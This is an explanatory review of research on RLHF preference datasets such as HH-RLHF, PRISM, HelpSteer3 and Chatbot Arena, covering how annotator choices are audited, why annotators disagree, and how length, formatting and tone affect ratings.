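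A second check uses the explanations that some annotators in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. One annotator picked a plan for a bike tour because the list format made the route easier to follow. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge whether 5,000 of these explanations mentioned any of the four features active in the pair. 60.4 percent did, compared with 33.3 percent for four random features that were inactive in that pair.

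This is decent evidence that the features concern things annotators notice, but not that the regression gets the direction right, because the judging model was instructed to ignore direction. For example, an annotator's praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators chose

A measurable preference is a feature that regularly differs between the two responses in a pair, so the labels could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response wins. The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the labels, so they show which preferences are measurable, and only the regression shows which ones annotators expressed.

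Response pairs differ in different ways in PRISM, which uses 21 models, and Community Alignment, which uses only one. In about 20 percent of PRISM's pairs, the responses differ in whether the model declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic. No feature in Community Alignment's list concerns declining to answer, but 13 percent of its pairs differ in emphasis on sustainability and 10 percent in emphasis on luxury.

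PRISM can therefore show that participants dislike it when a model won't take a position, with a win-rate change of −14 points. Community Alignment provides almost no evidence on this, so a developer who looked only at its expressed preferences might wrongly conclude that its annotators don't mind. Conversely, PRISM provides no evidence about sustainability, because none of its features concerns it.

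Some features are measurable but make no visible difference to the labels. In about 12 percent of PRISM's pairs, only one response presents the arguments of both sides, and participants on average favored neither kind of response (the win-rate change is 0). The number of features that count as expressed also depends on the size of the dataset, because small effects are easier to detect with more pairs.

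Which preferences can be measured with a dataset doesn't depend on its labels, so a developer can check this before paying annotators. If the responses don't differ in the ways that interest the developer, generating new ones then is much cheaper than discovering the problem after collecting 200,000 labels.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents another way to find features without listing them first. In ordinary Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by principles that developers wrote, whereas the inverse method infers principles from existing judgments. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals and ranks them by how well they fit the labels. If the final list is good, a model that follows it should be able to reproduce the original choices.

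Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs predicted the label, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were often broad, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and they missed the preference for Markdown formatting in Chatbot Arena. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, its principles held up better when both sets of features went into one regression. The two methods seem to find different things, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

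Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used a language model instead of a regression. For each of 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, they showed GPT-4o both responses, told it which one had won, and had it list likely reasons for the choice and the topics of the conversation. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons and 3,012 topics. They merged similar ones and dropped rare ones, which left 21 categories of preference and 21 of topic. They could then compare preferences across topics. Humor, for example, comes up far more often in the arts than in computer science.

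The 21 categories cover more than 89 percent of the reasons GPT-4o listed. That figure measures how well the categories summarize GPT-4o's answers, not how well they predict votes. A model that is shown which response won can nearly always generate a reason to favor it. "Clarity" is tagged on 48 percent of the votes, but the losing response may often have been just as clear.

Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to check GPT-4o's reasons. These raters also knew which response had won, and they selected GPT-4o's reason about 70 percent of the time from a list that included unrelated ones. So people find the reasons plausible, but the check can't establish that the reasons caused the votes. A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Models tuned on pairs tagged "concise" wrote responses about 60 percent shorter, so that tag at least corresponds to a real difference.

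Comparing topics also confuses what people prefer with how often they have a chance to express it. Humor may be a rare reason in computer science because people don't want jokes with their code, or because models hardly ever put jokes there, in which case the votes can't show what people think of them. A regression with an interaction between humor and topic can separate these explanations if enough coding pairs differ in humor.

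### Letting coefficients vary with the prompt and the user

Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote in Chatbot Arena as a consumer's choice between products. They use 128,317 votes on English conversations and describe each response by 13 features chosen in advance, including length, lists, tables, emoji, links and hedging. A language model also scores each response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They fit a separate constant for each chatbot so that its general popularity isn't attributed to its formatting. They count the vote "both are bad", which a standard preference pair can't record, as a third option.

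The coefficient for a feature then has three parts:

coefficient = average + shift for the prompt + deviation for the user

The shift depends on three scores that summarize the prompt, which Fradkin and colleagues constructed to predict how winning responses differ from losing ones. Raising the second score by one standard deviation increases the coefficient for length by 0.26, to 0.65, and the longer response's win rate rises from 60 to 66 percent. This is the same interaction as before, with a continuous score in place of a yes-or-no variable for coding. This version can detect shifts within a domain that a broad label like "coding" would hide. But the scores have no names, so they don't directly show whether length counts for more in medicine than in travel advice.

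The deviation for the user is harder to estimate, because the analysis treats each vote as if it came from a different person. It uses the overall pattern of choices to infer how much tastes vary. To test this, Fradkin and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 80,000 votes from users with known tastes, and tried to recover those tastes. They recovered large differences between users well but small ones poorly. Even the large differences are ambiguous, because the method can't distinguish two people with different tastes from one person who wants different things on different days.

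The accuracy scores contain errors too. A second language model agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81 percent of responses, but for fewer than half of those the first had called middling. Even so, unlike tagging or the autoencoder, this design can compare a well-formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one.

### What the coefficients leave open

All these results are correlations. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in win rate. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism itself. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, the user had asked about something else, such as an outfit for a formal event, and 75 percent of the annotators describe themselves as center or left-leaning. Researchers could test this explanation by adding sustainability to responses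 where it is relevant and checking whether they still lose.

A correlation found in an audit is enough reason to warn a developer about what a reward model may learn, but it doesn't justify a claim about what people value.

The feature names are also uncertain. The correlation between GPT-5-mini's marks and a feature's values averages only 0.33 across all features. GPT-5 also writes its descriptions from extreme cases, which may not be typical of the rest. One feature in HH-RLHF is described as "explicitly mentions children" and has a win-rate change of +8 points. Workers probably did not prefer responses because they mentioned children, and the feature may stand for a type of advice that happens to mention them. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs across a feature's whole range before relying on its name.

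Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, which is the most important restriction for comparing domains. They reasoned that correctness might decide most of those labels, and that embeddings probably don't capture it. Their results for HH-RLHF and the other datasets therefore mostly describe advice, opinion, conversation and creative requests. A preference for confident answers to such requests may be harmless or even sensible, but these results can't show whether the same annotators would choose a confident answer that is wrong.

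## When annotators disagree: error, taste or no settled preference

An audit can find a pattern in the labels regardless of what caused it. Disagreement between annotators, or inconsistency in one annotator's judgments, gives some evidence of whether the cause was error, taste or the lack of a settled preference.

### Agreement rates

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response, such as the 63 percent on which Anthropic's researchers and HH-RLHF's workers agreed. Since coin tosses would already give 50 percent, Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most it could be:

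κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting HH-RLHF's raw agreement of 63 percent for chance gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark 90 percent of responses as harmless, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of 0.17.

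NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have much higher kappas, but these come from a different formula. HelpSteer3's annotators score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. Two annotators who answer −1 and 1 prefer different responses, but their disagreement counts for 4, compared with 36 for answers of −3 and 3. A dataset can therefore have a high weighted kappa even if annotators often disagree about which response is slightly better.

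NVIDIA also removed disagreement before it calculated the final figures. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated single responses, the weighted kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA kept only the three most similar of up to five annotations and its vendor reviewed the work, and further filtering raised it to 0.791. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) again kept the three annotations that agreed most, then dropped any pair on which those three were more than two points apart.

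| HelpSteer3 domain | Pairs | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The table shows no more agreement about code than about general requests, though one might expect more because a program either works or doesn't. The filter could hide a difference, since it pushes agreement in every domain toward the same maximum. The share of pairs it removed from each domain would be more informative.

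The lower figure for multilingual requests doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement either. Those annotators worked for a different vendor and gave more answers near the middle of the scale, where chance alone produces smaller differences. The squared difference expected by chance is roughly twice the squared standard deviation, so the observed squared difference between two annotators averages about 2 × 1.70² × (1 − 0.857), or 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.87 for general requests, so the multilingual annotators may have disagreed slightly less in absolute terms.

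The filter also complicates a recent test of whether strong preferences are more reliable than weak ones. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, held out one HelpSteer3 annotator's judgment at a time and looked only at pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed. The held-out annotator picked the same response as the others 96 percent of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100 percent when it was stronger.

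NVIDIA's filter guarantees that 100 percent figure. If two annotators answer 2, a third who prefers the other response must answer −1 or lower, which is at least three points away, so NVIDIA would have dropped the pair. Three annotators can disagree about which response is better and still pass the filter only if they all chose "slightly better". Strong preferences may well be more reproducible, but testing this requires the annotations from before filtering.

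Even an unfiltered agreement rate wouldn't show why annotators disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The three sources can combine. For example, annotators from different groups may read an ambiguous prompt in consistently different ways.

### Mislabeled pairs in HH-RLHF

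*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for error. The researchers compared HH-RLHF's labels with the choices of eight reward models that score well on RewardBench. None of the models agreed with the worker on 7 percent of pairs, and only one to three did on another 19 percent. The researchers consider both groups unreliable, which together make up "over 25%" of the dataset. Unreliable pairs account for 39 percent of the harmless subset and 21 percent of the helpful subset.

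All eight models disagreed with the worker on one pair, in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The worker chose a response that suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs over one that recommends a large dog bed, a pillow and toys. This looks like a plain mistake, unless the worker was rewarding a joke.

To find out what went wrong elsewhere, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of support among the reward models. These annotators explained their choices and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability, and the table shows how common each was in three kinds of problem cases.

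| Source | No reward model supported the label | Both responses were bad | The new annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for how much a flaw matters | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

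Clear mistakes are the majority only in the first column, which is limited to pairs where most of the new annotators also rejected the original label. Even if 64 percent of all labels that no reward model supported were clear mistakes, they would make up about 4.5 percent of HH-RLHF. When the new annotators disagreed with each other, 94 percent of cases involved subjective requests, different criteria or different thresholds. The study therefore provides much better evidence for a modest number of clear mistakes than for an error rate of 25 percent.

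Yeh and colleagues built a corrected dataset, HH-Clean. They reversed the labels that no reward model supported, removed harmless pairs whose labels only one to three models supported, and left the rest alone. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the original and corrected versions separately. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the HH-Clean model's response to be at least as good as the original model's 77 percent of the time. The HH-Clean model also predicted 83 percent of test preferences correctly, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on the original data. But each model was tested on its own version's test set, and a cleaned test set should be easier to predict.

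The weakness is that the eight referees were themselves trained on preference data. At least five were trained partly on HH-RLHF, so they may repeat some of its errors rather than flag them. At least seven were trained on UltraFeedback or Nectar, which GPT-4 labeled. If GPT-4 favors a direct answer where a worker preferred a follow-up question, the referees can outvote the worker on a matter of taste. GPT-4o, which judged the final responses, may well have similar preferences.

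In the relabeling, the more reward models agreed with an original label, the more often the three people did too, so the committee does detect something that people recognize. People did not similarly check the improvement in the trained model. Another reward model gave the HH-Clean model an average score of 7.32, compared with 5.30 for the original. It gave a slightly higher score, 7.40, to a model trained on data in which every label that most of the committee opposed had been reversed, including labels that probably reflected taste. This would be expected if cleaning partly replaces the workers' tastes with the reward models' preferences.

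Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched HH-RLHF for errors by measuring how improbable each label was under a language model that had first been shown labeled pairs with similar prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each suspicious pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the label faulty in 32 percent of suspicious training pairs and 15 percent of randomly chosen ones.

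The 15 percent is closer to an estimate for the whole dataset, but it depends heavily on Gemini's judgment. Song and colleagues had two other models, from Meta and Anthropic, repeat the comparisons on the test set. All three models gave the same verdict on only 48 percent of pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but the other two models both agreed on only 38 of these. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, and Yeh and colleagues' annotators similarly had different thresholds.

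Repairing the suspected errors in the training data raised a model's accuracy on the original test labels only slightly, from 68.45 to 68.96 percent. This is roughly what the label-flip formula would suggest for random errors. Song and colleagues also found that a model trained on the unrepaired data, including the suspected labels, matched only 41 percent of those labels at the end of training, compared with 71 percent of a clean sample. The suspected labels clearly conflict with the rest of the dataset, but the labels of a worker with unusual tastes would too, so the conflict doesn't prove that they are errors.

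### Differences in taste

Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed examples from each of two other datasets to find out why annotators disagreed. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples per dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. Annotators differed over length, format and how much background knowledge a response should assume. For some requests, the choice depended on personal taste. Refusals were another frequent cause of disagreement. In some pairs only one response was a refusal, and in others the two responses were different kinds of refusal.

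Length is one of these causes, although researchers usually treat a preference for long responses as a bias that all annotators share. Longer responses could win 60 percent of the time, for example, because 60 percent of annotators always want the longer response and 40 percent always want the shorter. A single correction for length would then be wrong for nearly everyone. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the text, though, and didn't ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

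Community Alignment allows a more direct analysis because it records which annotator made each choice. Movva and colleagues extended their regression by giving every annotator a separate coefficient:

P(A chosen over B by annotator a) = σ(α + βₐ × z + γ × ℓ), with βₐ ~ Normal(β, τ²)

As before, z is a feature such as paragraphs instead of lists, and ℓ is the difference in length. β is the average coefficient, and τ measures how much annotators differ from one another. τ is largest for paragraphs instead of lists, at 0.42. That is almost twice the next largest value, 0.22, which is also for a format feature, whether a response to a request for drafted text is written as prose or as an outline or template.

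Most annotators prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent prefer paragraphs. Their model assumes that annotators' coefficients follow a normal distribution, with positive values indicating a preference for paragraphs. If 18 percent of the coefficients are above zero and their standard deviation (τ) is 0.42, the average must be about −0.38. Fewer than 4 percent of annotators would then like paragraphs as much as the average annotator likes lists. Most of those who prefer paragraphs do so only mildly, which may be why this minority is easy to overlook.

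These differences also persist from one conversation to the next. Movva and colleagues estimated each annotator's coefficient for this one feature from up to 16 of their conversations, then predicted their choices in the others. The AUC rose by as much as 1.1 percent over a model that treated everyone alike. The gain is small, but random choices between lists and paragraphs could not have produced it.

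An annotator's pattern of choices could reflect what they ask for as well as what they like. Someone who mostly requests letters will tend to choose responses in paragraphs, because that is how letters are written, and their later requests will probably be similar. To separate taste from the effect of what people request, researchers would need many annotators to judge the same pairs.

### Ratings that change

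Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often annotators contradict themselves. They matched prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where participants rate responses, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted a conflict when the same person's scores for two matched items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator had conflicting scores on 56 percent of matched items in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms.

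Both figures assume that similar prompts should get similar scores. That assumption is doubtful in PRISM because annotators score the response, not the prompt. In their narrowest search, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 conflicts, but only 65 involved identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 involved responses from the same model.

The 56 percent figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 matched pairs, 55 percent of which conflict. PRISM participants rate several models' answers to an opening prompt, so this pool probably includes many different responses to the same prompt, which a participant should rate differently. The conflict rate also stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, so prompt wording seems to have little effect on it.

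The 44 exact repeats are more convincing. Scores for the same prompt and response from the same model differed by an average of 35 points. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these cases to having no real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine view that hadn't settled. But they selected only repeats with conflicting scores, so these numbers don't measure how often people contradict themselves. A participant might also give the same greeting a lower score when a better one appears beside it.

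The PluriHarms comparison used seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis, only three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one prompt is worse. For instance, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Different scores are reasonable for these four pairs, yet they count as conflicts in the 37 percent figure.

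For the three equivalent pairs, 29 percent of score differences exceeded 15 points and 17 percent exceeded 30. This is fairly good evidence that wording matters, although the equivalence of one pair is also debatable. Its two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm scores of 80 and 65. The scores moved mostly in one direction, which doesn't look like random answering. Many annotators may have found the first wording more alarming, which could be a framing effect.

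Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency when they found that filtering annotators can change whether a prompt counts as harmful. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers then simulated majority votes among five annotators, with 50 points as the threshold for harm, and report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, they instead give counts of 17 reversals with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only the less consistent ones, without explaining how these relate to the percentage.

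A larger problem is that prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. An annotator who gives every prompt about child harm a score of 100 counts as perfectly consistent, while one who separates mild cases from severe ones counts as less consistent. Filtering by this measure can remove careful annotators along with careless ones, and it may favor people who rate whole themes as harmful. The reversals are good evidence that close decisions depend on who does the rating, but weaker evidence that the removed ratings reflected no preference. A rating can also change without changing which of two responses wins.

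Many annotators' judgments could also change at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may alter what people reward. They write a response's score as r(x, y | s), where x is the prompt, y the response and s the annotator's state, so the dataset records an average over states. Suppose annotators choose a comforting response 50 percent of the time when rested and 60 percent when strained. If strained annotators give 80 percent of the labels, the comforting response wins 58 percent overall, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that.

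Agreement checks would probably miss this effect, because strained annotators might still agree closely with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests of this hypothesis but have not measured an effect. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation, with less from ranking responses.

### Which explanation fits which requests

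Taste explains disagreement best in everyday advice. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user wants more ideas for a visit to San Diego. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. Which is better depends on who is traveling. Annotators can also disagree when one response answers a practical request immediately and the other asks a question first, as in a conversation about getting laundry clean. But everyday advice also includes the example of the dog's Christmas present, so a developer can't assume that every disputed label in this domain reflects taste.

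Many HH-RLHF labels for harmful requests may reflect a forced choice. Yeh and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other more in the harmless half than in the helpful half, which seems surprising given how often the reward models' rankings contradicted the workers' labels there. The annotators probably agreed more because they often judged both responses bad. The original workers couldn't give that answer, so they had to pick one, perhaps based on a minor detail. Reversing such a label or modeling the worker's taste wouldn't make it informative. Where one response refuses and the other helps, Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that real differences of opinion matter more.

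Annotators most plausibly lack a preference in routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks. Ghafouri and colleagues put all 18 PRISM repeats with this kind of content in their "non-attitude" category, but this evidence is partly circular because they considered the type of content when choosing the category. The evidence that annotators form opinions on the spot about political and moral questions is thin, since only four of the 44 repeats had value-laden content.

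In PluriHarms, themes account for more than four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as annotators do, and demographic traits predict almost none of it. The subject of a prompt therefore seems to affect inconsistency more than who rates it does, though a theme that mixes mild and severe prompts would produce the same pattern.

Simple error should be easiest to identify in code and science, but even there a label can mix correctness with taste. HelpSteer3 instructed code annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Two experienced programmers may disagree because one missed a bug or because one likes more comments, and a kappa of 0.897 is compatible with either. Running the code would at least show which of them had chosen a program that works.

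## Everyday questions and creative writing: length, formatting and tone

For everyday questions and creative writing, researchers have to infer what people want mostly from what they choose, because no test can show which of two packing lists or short stories is better the way running a program shows whether it works. People tend to choose longer answers. They may want the extra material, or they may take length as a sign of quality without reading closely.

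### What raised ratings in PRISM

PRISM can help to separate these explanations because its participants rated several answers to the same opening prompt and also wrote comments on what they had read. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these responses, rated by 1,396 participants. They computed 12 features from each response's text, such as its length, its lists and headings, and phrases like "great question". They then fitted

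rating = c + m + p + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂

where x₁ to x₁₂ are the features. The constant c differs for each conversation, which removes whatever the answers have in common, such as the prompt and how generously the participant tends to rate. The constants m and p do the same for the model that wrote the response and for its position on the screen. Each coefficient gives the number of points, on a scale from 1 to 100, that go with one standard deviation more of a feature among answers to the same prompt.

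| Feature of the response | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of the word count) | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off, repetition or invented dialogue) | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
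| Praise or validation of the user | +0.09 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length has the largest coefficient, although the survey of participants' stated priorities did not cover it. For scale, the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The model and the screen position alone account for 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all 12 features raises this to 25.6 percent, so most of what made participants prefer one answer to another is missing from the table.

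Later in each conversation, participants compared two responses from the same model, and length still raised ratings, but by only 1.84 points. The drop suggests that part of the 5.56 points comes from other differences between models' answers that are correlated with length.

These answers were also very short, with a median of 57 words, and 13 percent stopped mid-sentence because they had reached the length limit. Someone who asks about a career change or a religious conflict would understandably want a longer answer.

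### Wanting more or mistaking more for better

Participants' written comments suggest that many of them did want longer or more detailed answers. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for explicit requests and found that 24 percent of participants asked for such answers at least once, while 7 percent asked for shorter ones. The search caught only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found, so the true shares are probably higher.

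Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers also match their ratings. For each participant, Chen and colleagues subtracted the share of conversations with a request for longer answers from the share with a request for shorter ones, leaving out the conversation whose ratings they were trying to explain. As this difference goes from 0 to 1, the length coefficient falls by 6.16. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a coefficient of roughly 5.56 − 6.16, or −0.6, and so would not favor longer answers. Hardly anyone was that consistent, so this is an extrapolation, but the direction is clear. The coefficient still falls by 3.50 when the calculation uses only earlier conversations. If length raised ratings only by fooling people, there would be little reason to expect their ratings to follow their requests.

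However, requests about length had no detectable relation to how much length counted in the same conversation. People may complain about length mainly when all the answers are too long, in which case their complaints would be weak evidence of how they rank those answers.

Participants' stated general priorities were much less informative than their requests about length. Knowing which of seven qualities, such as factuality or creativity, a participant ranked above the others didn't help predict how much they rewarded length. The exception was that participants who gave a higher absolute rating to the importance of a model reflecting their values rewarded length less, which Chen and colleagues had not expected.

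There is also some evidence for the less flattering explanation. Participants perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative", whereas the number of names and numbers per 100 words made almost no difference to that impression. Participants may have used length as a shortcut, but judging informativeness by the total amount of information would produce the same pattern, because an answer twice as long with the same density of names and numbers contains twice as many. The "factual and informative" item also combines truth with quantity, and none of the 12 features measures whether a claim is true.

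*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When evaluators scored each quality separately instead of giving one overall judgment, language models became noticeably better at judging factual accuracy, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. The crowdworkers probably missed many of the errors. If they had noticed them but cared more about length, their separate accuracy scores should have reflected the errors.

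Some researchers reply that style is part of what makes an answer good. A chapter on RLHF in a Manning textbook argues that style can't be cleanly separated from information, and that people benefit even if training only makes models more fun to talk to. This is persuasive for a clear layout or a pleasant tone, because readers can judge whether they enjoy it. It is weaker for a long answer that contains false claims, because readers who prefer it for being informative are misled.

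In PRISM, much of the reward for length probably reflects a wish for more content in answers that were too short. The argument that readers favor longer answers by mistake is stronger where they can't easily check what they are told. Neither study added words while keeping the information fixed, so neither can show exactly how much of the effect each explanation accounts for.

### Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena

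Chatbot Arena is a harder test for the idea that people just want enough detail, because its responses average about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and longer ones still win more often. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that a response one standard deviation longer wins 60 percent of the time, but that is a big difference in length. A tenth of the responses have at most 81 tokens and another tenth have 1,700 or more. If the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation longer is about 3.3 times as long. Doubling the length would raise the win rate from 50 to only about 56 percent.

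This estimate compares responses that a language model scored as equally accurate, so longer answers aren't winning only because they contain fewer errors, provided the model's scores are reliable. A perfectly accurate response beats an otherwise identical one scored 7 out of 10 about 57 percent of the time. A score of 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim. More than tripling a response's length therefore sways the average voter slightly more than removing a small mistake.

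Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9 percent of users prefer shorter responses. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the PRISM data for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average length coefficient was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of participants have a negative one, meaning they prefer shorter responses. The close match is partly luck, since both figures depend on an assumed distribution, but both datasets suggest that people who consistently prefer brevity are a small minority.

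People may prefer shorter responses in a much larger share of *conversations*. In PRISM, the length coefficient varied as much between one participant's conversations as it did between participants. Combining the two sources of variation gives a standard deviation of √(0.17² + 0.17²), or 0.24, so length would count against a response in about one conversation in six. The Arena analysis can't separate the two.

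Users are far more divided on formatting. The average user prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one 54 percent of the time, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42 percent of users prefer no table. Emoji help slightly on average, but 46 percent of users dislike them. A single reward model would learn to favor adding a few of both, and each would displease nearly half of users.

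Lists, headings and bold text have very little effect once the regression includes length. LMSYS, the organization that ran Chatbot Arena, reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and Markdown (the code that produces headings, lists and bold text) to the regression behind the site's chatbot rankings. The rankings changed, and Arena describes length as the dominant style factor and the Markdown effects as "second order". It repeated the comparison for prompts it classes as hard, but this category doesn't correspond to a subject such as travel or fiction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* later described a competing leaderboard whose rankings adjust for length, Markdown and loading time.

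Movva and colleagues seem to contradict this. With word count held fixed, they found that Markdown formatting changed the win rate in Arena by +19 points, meaning the more formatted response won almost 60 percent of the time. But their regression has no separate constant for each chatbot. If better chatbots also use more formatting, the estimated effect of formatting includes some of the effect of their other strengths. When Fradkin and colleagues accounted for accuracy and style, the advantage of chatbots with high benchmark scores shrank by about half, which fits this explanation.

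In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win-rate change of −48 points, so the response in paragraphs won only about 26 percent of the time. One model wrote all the responses, so differences between chatbots can't explain this result. Many of the printed examples concern travel, and lists suit a planned bike tour or a choice of airports. Among these annotators, the liking for lists seems to be a real preference about format, though not everybody shares it, and it varied with age, education and gender.

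Length may matter less in HH-RLHF. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as features in reward models trained on that dataset. The features improved predictions, but mainly in combination, and each had only a weak effect by itself.

### How the request changes the preference

The reward for length in PRISM depends on what the participant asked. It increases by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. It is also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and 0.96 points higher in conversations about the participant's values. A long prompt usually contains more to respond to, and a controversial question has more sides to cover. Participants perceived longer answers as summarizing more viewpoints. The reward for lists and headings showed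 no clear change with prompt length or type of conversation.

Length counts for more on questions that need longer answers, which would be harder to explain if people rewarded length only as a signal of effort. Some confusion could still contribute to this pattern, because controversial questions can also be hard to check.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found something similar in Arena votes with a completely different method. Among the reasons that GPT-4o suggested for people's choices, thoroughness was most common in politics and in food and agriculture. The other leading reasons also varied by topic:

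| Reason | Share of all votes | Topics where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | Computing, engineering |
| Thoroughness | 39% | Politics, food and agriculture |
| Accuracy | 29% | Sports, history |
| Conciseness | 15% | General knowledge, sports |
| Engagement | 11% | Writing and literature, creativity |
| Innovation | 5% | Writing and literature, creativity |
| Humor | 1% | Arts and humanities, culture and society |

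Most of this is unsurprising. People who ask who won a match want a short, correct answer, and people who ask for a poem want something original. But GPT-4o was told to give the most likely *stylistic* reasons, so it probably overstated style and understated content. The same tag can also cover different preferences. In computing, "concise" often referred to short code, so a vote with that tag doesn't necessarily mean the user wanted a short explanation.

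Fradkin and colleagues' prompt scores show which features of a response a developer could adjust to suit the prompt. Besides the score that raises the longer response's win rate to 66 percent, another is highest for prompts whose winning answers were long and heavily formatted. An increase of one standard deviation in that score raises the win rate of a response with a table from 54 to 57 percent. None of the three scores makes a noticeable difference for emoji, even though users disagree strongly about using them. A developer can therefore learn something about the right length from the prompt, but would have to know the user to decide whether to include emoji.

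### Jokes, informality and warmth

Unlike length, the same tone can win in one dataset and lose in another. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit and Chatbot Arena favor informal language, while HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavor it. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in the same way on jokes. Of the 12 general features they compared across datasets, informal tone had the largest effect in PRISM, and that effect was negative. In a separate analysis of PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language was associated with a 9-point increase in win rate. On Reddit, the increase was 7 points for slang and 10 points for offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance.

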